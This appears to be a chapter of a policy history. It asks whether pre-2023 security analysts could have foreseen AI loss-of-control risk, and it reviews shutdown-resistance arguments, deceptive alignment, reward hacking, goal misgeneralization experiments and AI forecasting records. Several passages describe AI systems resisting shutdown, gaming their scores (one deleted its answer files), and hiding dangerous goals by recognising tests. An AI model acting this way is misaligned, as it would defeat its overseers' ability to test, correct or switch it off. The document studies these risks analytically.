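Before February 2019, a defence adviser without technical training had little reason to think that language models mattered to AGI risk. The clearest account of AI for such readers was probably the CNAS primer, which correctly described the systems of the time as narrow. By 2017, researchers had found evidence of predictable gains from scale in several kinds of deep learning, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* notes, but the work was technical. A policy reader would have come across little more than JASON's aside that bigger networks predicted words better.

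OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 in a short web post written in ordinary language. The post explained that OpenAI had trained the model "simply to predict the next word", but that it could do some reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising without task-specific training. OpenAI also held back the full model for fear of malicious use, which gave security specialists a direct reason to read the post. Those who did would have learned that the line between narrow and general AI was less clear than the standard briefings made it, and that the results were still weak. When the Congressional Research Service wrote that November that general AI was many decades away, GPT-2 alone did not show that this was wrong, but it would have been fair to expect a sentence on the new kind of system.

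"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, was harder to read, though its abstract states plainly enough that loss follows a power law in model size, data and computation. A computer scientist could have explained to an adviser in one conversation that builders now had a rough way to predict how much a larger model would improve, and that companies could be expected to use it. But few advisers probably knew there was anything to ask about.

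Ignorance is harder to excuse after GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly summary of AI progress for general readers, came out that March. It reported that GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, and that the increase in scale had led to "surprising behavior" that the smaller model mostly lacked. It also reported that GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks and lost to them on others, including SuperGLUE. The CSET study, which came from within the security world, followed two months later. By the time the Chinchilla paper appeared in March 2022, an analyst who still wrote that AI systems could do only the task they had been trained for was about two years out of date.

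However, these sources contain almost nothing about loss of control. GPT-3 only produced text in response to prompts. Brown and colleagues suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions", but GPT-3 was not such a system. Other experiments, most of them on much smaller programs, examined whether machines that do pursue goals would pursue the ones their builders intended.

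## Evidence that AI systems could escape control, and the demand for concrete proof

The theory of loss of control predates language models. It makes claims about how a machine could end up with a goal that nobody intended, and about what a capable machine would do in pursuit of almost any goal. Before 2023, experiments supported the claim about unintended goals fairly well, but the claim about what a machine would then do rested mainly on reasoning.

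### Why many goals favour survival and resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Another speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some listeners might have preferred chess machines, so Omohundro explained how a chess robot could do harm.

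Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games. Even without fear of death or ill will towards people, it would have a reason to block its off switch, because it can't win games once it is turned off. It would also have a reason to break into other machines and copy itself there, because more computers would let it play more games.

Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if it kept running, and its operator reaches for the switch. If the robot does nothing, it wins none of them. If it tries to stop the operator and has a 5% chance of succeeding, it can expect

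0.05 × 1,000 = 50

more wins, so a robot that maximises expected wins will try. Its designers could discourage this by making the robot count any such attempt as a loss of 100 games. The attempt is then worth 50 − 100 = −50, and the robot lets the operator switch it off. But if a better robot has a 20% chance of succeeding, the attempt is worth 200 − 100 = 100, and the penalty no longer works. The designers would have to set the penalty for abilities they might not know the machine had.

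Omohundro also thought a capable machine would guard its goal against change. A program that valued books, for example, would have a reason to stop anyone from altering it to burn them, because its later actions would then defeat its original goal. He expected barriers to fail because the machine would treat them as problems to solve. People correct software by changing it or switching it off, and by Omohundro's argument a machine would have reasons to resist both.

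*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this reasoning into two theses, which Nick Bostrom repeated in *Superintelligence* two years later. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

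Even a modest goal might not limit an AI system. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom qualified both theses. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. As for instrumental convergence, an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or whose rivals are as strong as it is, may not benefit from trying to acquire more. Philosophers have since questioned the logic of the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it.

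The argument is therefore conditional. It applies to a machine that has a goal extending into the future, understands that people can switch it off, and can act to prevent this. AlphaGo could choose moves on a board but had no means of affecting anything else. Omohundro and Bostrom neither gave nor claimed to give a reason to fear the systems that JASON and CNAS were describing.

### How a machine could learn the wrong goal

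Omohundro and Bostrom said little about where a learned goal would come from. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), written with support from MIRI, addressed that question.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system is for from what it pursues. A bottle cap is for keeping water in a bottle, but it does not pursue anything. A person searched through possible designs and chose one that worked. Training a neural network is a similar search, in which a program adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Most of the resulting networks are like the bottle cap, but a network might learn to search too, by considering possible plans, scoring each one and choosing the best. The researchers called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below", because its search takes place beneath the search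 that produced it. Programmers write the training objective but not the one the network uses to score its plans, which is whatever happened to work well in training.

They illustrated the danger with an imaginary maze in which every door is red. The programmers reward the agent for reaching a door:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

But another objective fits the same rewards equally well:

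O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

The two goals earn the same reward in every training maze, so the programmers cannot tell from the rewards which one the agent has learned. If they later put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skilfully go to the wrong things.

Hubinger and colleagues gave separate names to two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of writing a training objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the network to adopt that objective. They also described "deceptive alignment", in which a network understands what its trainers reward and performs well to serve some other goal, so it could pass every test they gave it.

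All of these arguments were theoretical. The Hubinger team wrote that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimizer are "very poorly understood". They also compared training with evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, but warned readers not to expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful statement of the whole argument before 2023 was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people.

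He broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the probabilities up to a given premise gives the chance that it and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
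| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

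Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His reasons for doubt are as useful as the figures. On premise 3, he thought that training systems hard against any power-seeking people could observe might help a lot. On premise 4, he expected plenty of warnings from weaker systems, which people might act on in time. On premise 5, he compared a trillion dollars of damage with past disasters. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and it is a big step from there to humanity losing all its power.

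He also distrusted the exercise, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. A chain of premises can also bias the answer downwards, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. To check for this bias, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

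These figures are one person's opinions, so they cannot prove that the risk was 5%, but they do show how much a sceptic would have to change them to reach a lower estimate. The analysts' usual objection, that AGI was a long way off, bears mainly on premise 1. If someone put that premise at 20% and accepted the rest of Carlsmith's figures, the total would be 0.20 × 0.079, or about 1.6%, roughly a third of the original 5%.

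Carlsmith's report appeared in 2021, too late for the White House committee, JASON and CNAS to use, but they could have read Omohundro and Bostrom.

### Programs that exploited their scores

By 2018, researchers had a growing collection of cases of reward hacking, in which a program scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The CNAS primer of June 2018 listed cases for policymakers.

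The best-known example was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. The targets reappeared after being hit, so the program learned to circle through the same few and never finished the race. This earned more points than finishing could have. A program that played Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve ways of moving evolved ways of falling over instead. In a naval strategy game, a program that developed its own combat rules gave its top score to a rule that got itself credited for the other rules' success. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers to its test and received a perfect score.

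Omohundro had described this kind of failure ten years earlier. He said that a chess robot told to maximise a counter of games won can increase the counter without playing. The program that deleted the answers did something similar.

CNAS took the cases seriously. It quoted a survey by 50 researchers, which found that simulated evolution often exploits a loophole in a measure because that is simpler than doing the task. It also imagined a system that defends a military computer network, learns that people are a major source of malicious software, and locks them out. So security analysts had seen the evidence of reward hacking in a document written for them, and had worked out how the problem might appear in their own field.

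But it was reasonable for analysts to treat reward hacking as an engineering problem. Each failure came from a badly written objective, which a designer could rewrite. People noticed the failure by watching the program play, and the boat did nothing to stop them from turning it off. CNAS discussed reward hacking as one of the dangers of brittle and unpredictable systems (claim E), and the evidence of 2018 fitted that category.

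### The coin experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a correct objective could also produce the wrong behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

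They called this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguished it from ordinary failure, in which a system that meets something new stops doing anything sensible. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through the game, written τ. One is that the agent acts as if it were pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is merely a device following fixed habits. The probability of the path on the first explanation is

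p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

summed over all the rewards it might be pursuing, where η(R) is how plausible each reward seemed before anyone watched. If this probability is higher than the one for the device, and the agent also earns little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. The definition concerns only behaviour. It does not require anything inside the network that resembles an intention.

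Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games.

- **Cheese.** They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner.
- **Lines and gems.** They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.
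- **Keys and chests.** They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always paid to collect a key. When they reversed the numbers, the agent collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were useless.

The coin agent became much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

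Later work has made the coin result look narrower. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for the coin in the agent's internal state and concluded that the state did not represent it. So the agent probably missed the coin because it had never learned to notice it, not because it preferred the wall. During training, it could win without noticing the coin.

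Trinh and Nguyen also let the agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its results, but requests that depended on the agent's internal state came only after it had made a mistake. Although the setting was a game, this is discouraging for anyone hoping that a system will report its own confusion.

### What toy cases can show

A toy case can show that a failure is possible. The boat race showed that a learning system does not always do what its objective is meant to encourage, and the coin experiments showed that even a correct objective does not guarantee the intended behavior. Hubinger and colleagues had described this second failure in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues produced it in 2021, so at least one of the theory's predictions had passed a test.

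In training, though, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the rewards couldn't teach the agents which of the two to pursue, and it would have been surprising if every agent had guessed correctly. It was more informative that the agents stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal. The game generated thousands of different levels to teach general skills, and this variety made the agents good at running and jumping but didn't teach them to pursue the coin.

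Toy cases can't show how often such failures happen in systems that people use. Researchers built the mazes to produce the failure, and lists of loopholes leave out the programs that behaved as intended. These cases also didn't test the dangerous part of the theory, that an AI would resist being shut down and acquire resources. The coin agent had no off switch, and extra computers would have been no use to it.

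Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had put it at the end of the level themselves. Nobody has a similar list of the accidental patterns in the training of a program that negotiates contracts or guards a network. More varied training will probably remove many of these patterns, but developers may discover the rest only when the program encounters a new situation.

### Who asked for concrete proof

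Critics of the security literature often say that analysts demanded concrete evidence before they would take AGI risk seriously, but the texts from before 2023 mostly imply this demand. JASON reported "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI, and President Obama trusted later generations to see the problem coming. Both relied on something like the rule that planners should ignore a danger until someone proves it, though neither stated it. CNAS made no such demand and recommended more spending on safety.

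Baum, who disagreed with this reasoning, described it in 2018. He wrote that the idea that machines will take over "is easy enough to dismiss, given that humans remain firmly in control". Kraus was more explicit in the security publication Lawfare, where he called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "unproven". But he was writing in 2025 about a book that claimed near certainty, and he added that uncertainty also means the risk can't be ruled out and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

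The best argument for waiting came from inside the debate on AI risk. Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. "We don't have examples of this so far", Garfinkel said. On his view, this is reassuring, and there will be time to respond when examples appear.

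Carlsmith agreed that early warnings were likely. He expected weaker systems to lie, break out of contained environments or take resources without permission, and to do it clumsily enough for people to notice. He wrote that such behaviour should make people very worried. He didn't think GPT-3's false statements qualified, because they weren't strategic. But he gave three reasons not to rely on warnings. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, as the history of climate change shows. Some developers will go ahead anyway, for profit or to keep up with rivals. And more capable systems will be better at working out what people are looking for, so the warnings may become rarer even if the danger remains.

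Carlsmith's last reason affects how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system in ten has a dangerous goal, and that a clumsy system of this kind gives itself away in testing 80% of the time. If a system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

But if a dangerous system recognises the test and gives itself away only 10% of the time, the chance after a pass is

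(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%,

which is hardly lower than before. For this to happen, the system has to know when people are testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use.

The systems of 2016 to 2019 were too limited to test Omohundro's argument. A Go program could not resist its operators whether or not he was right, so the fact that none did was not evidence against him. The absence of AGI was good evidence about timing, but not about whether a more general system would be controllable.

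### Capability, mechanism and harm

"Concrete proof" could mean proof that machines can overpower people, that something would lead them to try, or that they have done damage. By the end of 2022, researchers had met some of these standards but not others.

| What needs proof | Evidence by the end of 2022 | When first met |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a system plans, acts and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | Programs had beaten champions at Go, and GPT-3 had done many written tasks, but no system combined these abilities | Not before 2023 |
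| Mechanism: a system exploits a badly written objective | Boat race, Tetris and other cases | By June 2018, when CNAS listed them |
| Mechanism: a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers reward | Coin, maze and key experiments | May 2021, in video games |
| Mechanism: a system resists correction or gathers power to serve its goal | Arguments and mathematical models | Not before 2023, outside toy settings |
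| Harm: a system beyond human control causes a catastrophe | None | Not met |

Analysts who said before 2023 that there was no proof of capability or harm were right. But by 2018, games and simulations had provided evidence of mechanisms by which AI systems could escape control, so it was wrong to say there was none. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened too late to support or undermine either position.

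Some people in the security world connected the toy cases with the theory before ChatGPT. In their 2022 study for the National Intelligence University, Kilian and colleagues cited Omohundro and Carlsmith, described game-playing agents that pursued points at the expense of the game's purpose, and explained Hubinger's idea of a learned objective in a footnote. They noted that the subject, once left mostly to Hollywood, was now receiving serious debate. They wrote in a personal capacity, but they treated loss of control as something an intelligence analyst could study before a disaster happened.

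### Should planners wait for proof?

The case for waiting, set out in full, has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Security planners should work on a danger only when they have concrete evidence of it.
2. There is no concrete evidence that AI systems will escape human control.
3. So planners should not work on it yet.

The second premise was partly true. Most of the disagreement is about the first.

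There are good reasons to demand concrete proof. Anyone can invent catastrophes, from hostile aliens to physics experiments that destroy the planet, and planners can't prepare for them all. Claims that nobody can test are also easy to abuse. In October 2002, President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's nuclear plans, because the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Analysts who remembered this had reason to distrust any argument that missing evidence was a reason to hurry.

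AGI deserved more attention than most of these imagined disasters, such as an attack by hostile aliens, because people were trying to build it. Baum had counted 45 projects in 30 countries doing research on AGI, some of them at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Parts of the theory were also testable, as the coin experiments later showed, so a planner could have asked its supporters for predictions instead of taking their word.

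The main argument against waiting for proof is that the first complete proof might be the disaster itself. If a machine became able to defeat attempts to correct it, people might find out only when their attempts failed. Waiting works well for dangers such as faulty drones, which cause small accidents that teach engineers how to make the next model safer. Carlsmith expected loss of control to arrive partly in this way, with failures that people could contain before any they could not. Nobody knew how long such a period would last, and planners who intended to rely on it needed some idea of what they would do when it began.

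Critics of the analysts also point out that security planners prepare for things that have never happened. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, yet governments have spent decades planning to prevent one. Defenders can reply that nuclear weapons had a proven mechanism and hostile owners. By the time strategists began to write about deterrence, the United States had tested a bomb and destroyed two cities, and after 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Planners had to guess how a war might start, but they knew what the weapons would do. In 2018 nobody had built a machine that could overpower its operators, and the expectation that such a machine would be hostile was inferred from theory. Kraus adds that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while advanced AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

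This reply is largely right about the Cold War, but nuclear weapons were also unproven at first. Kilian and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day but had no material that would make it work. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, almost six years before the first test. In 2018, the evidence for AI risk was at a stage somewhere between Szilard's idea and the Berlin experiment. Researchers had shown that learning systems could pursue the wrong goal, but not that a system would defend itself while doing so.

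The comparison is imperfect because Roosevelt's advisers feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so they had a hostile owner to worry about before any weapon existed. Carlsmith answers that with AI, the hostility could come from the machine. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal might work against the people trying to contain it. This argument assumes that the theory is correct, so it gives doubters no reason to accept the theory, but it does explain why the stakes would be unusual if it were correct. Stories such as Szilard's also survive because he was right, while most people whom experts dismissed as dreamers left no such record.

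The American government's first grant for uranium research, in early 1940, was $6,000 for experiments to find out whether a chain reaction could work. Security institutions could have responded to the reward-hacking cases on a similarly small scale, by paying for tests of whether learning systems acquire goals that nobody gave them. Langosco and colleagues ran such tests by adapting a public set of video games that had existed since 2019.

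## Forecasts made from 2020 to 2022, and how they came out

Experiments like the coin game could show how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal, but not when systems would be capable enough for this to matter. The surveys gave dates, but these shifted by decades with the wording of the question. Between 2020 and 2022, a few forecasters put much more work into estimating the timing, and the dates for some of their predictions have now passed. Their record is a good guide to what a careful person could have foreseen in the last years before ChatGPT.

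### Cotra's model of computing trends

Ajeya Cotra, who like Carlsmith worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, at about 32% a year instead of 3%, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This was a much higher bar than Horowitz's, who had used "transformative" for anything well beyond a single narrow task.

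Her model, which Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, announced that September, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used biology as a guide. A human brain might perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes roughly 10²⁴ between birth and the age of 30. All the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution might have performed about 10⁴¹. Her other "anchors" fell between these two.
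2. Estimate how fast algorithms improve, since a better algorithm needs less computation to reach the same result.
3. Project how many operations a dollar will buy.
4. Project how much a developer will spend on one training run.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into a single quantity for each year:

effective computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic improvement since 2020.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year a developer spends $1 billion, gets 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and has algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The effective computation is 10²⁸ operations. If step 1 gave an 8% chance that 10²⁸ operations or fewer would be enough, the modeled chance of transformative AI by that year is also 8%. All three factors grow over time, so the probability rises. In the 2020 version of the forecast, it reached 50% around 2050.

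Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary trend analysis that a defence economist could have checked. Step 1 is much less reliable, because its anchors span 17 powers of ten and a machine may need far more or far less computation than a brain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

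Two years later, Cotra (2022) shortened her timelines in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative and had come to think that developers might reach it by training systems on short tasks. The field had also advanced faster than she expected. She noted that regulation and the huge investment required could each slow progress.

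*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published by the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but far off on algorithms. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243, so developers had about 65 times as much effective computation from algorithmic progress as her model allowed. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

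A security analyst could easily have missed the model in 2020. It was over 200 pages long, and she announced it on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI. She asked readers not to share its key graphs widely because it did not represent her employer's official view.

### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

Cotra's main prediction can't be checked for decades, but Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, wanted predictions he could check within a year. In August 2021 his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and asked them to predict the best scores any AI system would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022).

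| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (labelling images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system in August 2021 got 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast. After one year the best score was already within two points of the 52% expected for 2025. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

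The MATH error was so large partly because of luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The MMLU error did not depend on such luck, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had already reached about the winning score in March.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. Each test carried a $5,000 prize, or about $20 per person for each question, and the website limited how much uncertainty people could express. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict MATH results in 2026 without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% by then. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and argued that real progress would need new algorithms. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher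 would have done worse than the forecasters, though nobody had recorded such researchers' predictions in advance.

Progress was slower than forecast on only one of Steinhardt's four tests, which measured resistance to deliberately altered images. JASON had illustrated this weakness with the panda. Analysts who warned about brittle systems had therefore identified a problem that was proving hard to fix. But Horowitz and Scharre had also warned in 2018 of a world in which performance outpaced safety, and the results of the four tests suggested that this was happening.

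### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people to make forecasts from June through October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had proved accurate in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

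Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, before the organisers mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments.

It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that the stakes are extreme but feedback comes too slowly to reward anyone. For distant questions the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants give their own forecast and also predict the other forecasters' answers, and the best predictors of those answers earn the most. This is meant to make people study the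 evidence to work out what careful colleagues would conclude. However, it may reward knowing the crowd's opinion instead of the truth, and superforecasters, who form a fairly small community, had an advantage in guessing one another's views.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

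Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of argument. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In their data, people who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

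Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed partly about timing. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and fully would exist by 2070. One participant recalled that many of them saw the latest progress as the kind of hype that had disappointed people before. Even when the survey told both groups to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while AI experts put it at 6%.

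Both groups' figures are open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a top priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. People who often work with probabilities are probably less affected, but nobody had tested by how much.

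### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the near future, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a test of whether a system understands long passages. The Olympiad question was about the annual mathematics contest for high-school students, in which AI systems reached a gold-medal standard in July 2025.

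| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. They made their forecasts on MATH and MMLU after Steinhardt's contest had shown how fast those scores could rise.

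The results were about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios from all four rows would give about 65, but the rows are not independent evidence, because the same improvement in language models explains all four results. The 2.5 figure is therefore a better measure of how strongly the results support the experts. It gives some reason to lean towards their view of how fast AI moves, but not a strong one.

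On the tournament's climate technology questions, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists may simply expect rapid change in their own field, and that expectation happened to be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

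Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly, and both suit simple rules. So the result doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted AI progress by extending trends, and the forecasters who saw a score of 6.9% on MATH in 2021 had no useful trend to extend. Where a long trend existed, as it did for spending on training runs, extending it was a sensible starting point. Superforecasters expected the most expensive run before the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023,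 probably cost about $60 million.

Those low spending forecasts had a large effect on longer-range predictions. When the superforecasters' median expectations for spending, hardware prices and algorithms replaced Cotra's in her own model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. The superforecasters also had doubts that went beyond trends in computing. With their figures, the model gave transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave it 3.75% in the survey after the tournament, on a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

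Opinion has since moved toward earlier dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, even Cotra's original date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If the later part of that range is right, an analyst who wrote in 2019 that AGI was decades away will have been correct. Forecasters who have underestimated AI for years may well be doing so again, but a good record on test scores is weak evidence about the ability to do most human jobs.

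These results don't show who was right about extinction, because accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a later contest, in which 421 people had made predictions about AI in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, but they were no more accurate than those who expected this later. The group's median forecasts were good on several tests. For example, it predicted a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. But even this group, probably among the most optimistic about AI progress anywhere, forecast $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for three leading AI companies, when the outcome was $30.4 billion.

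### What this means for the analysts

The forecasts are evidence against calling the analysts negligent for failing to predict the speed of progress. Samotsvety's members were good at forecasting, interested in AI and paid for their time. The superforecasters had four months, access to specialists who disagreed with them, and the published results from GPT-3 and the scaling studies. They still gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, so it would be unfair to expect better from an adviser in 2018 who had none of these advantages and whose job was to write about drones.

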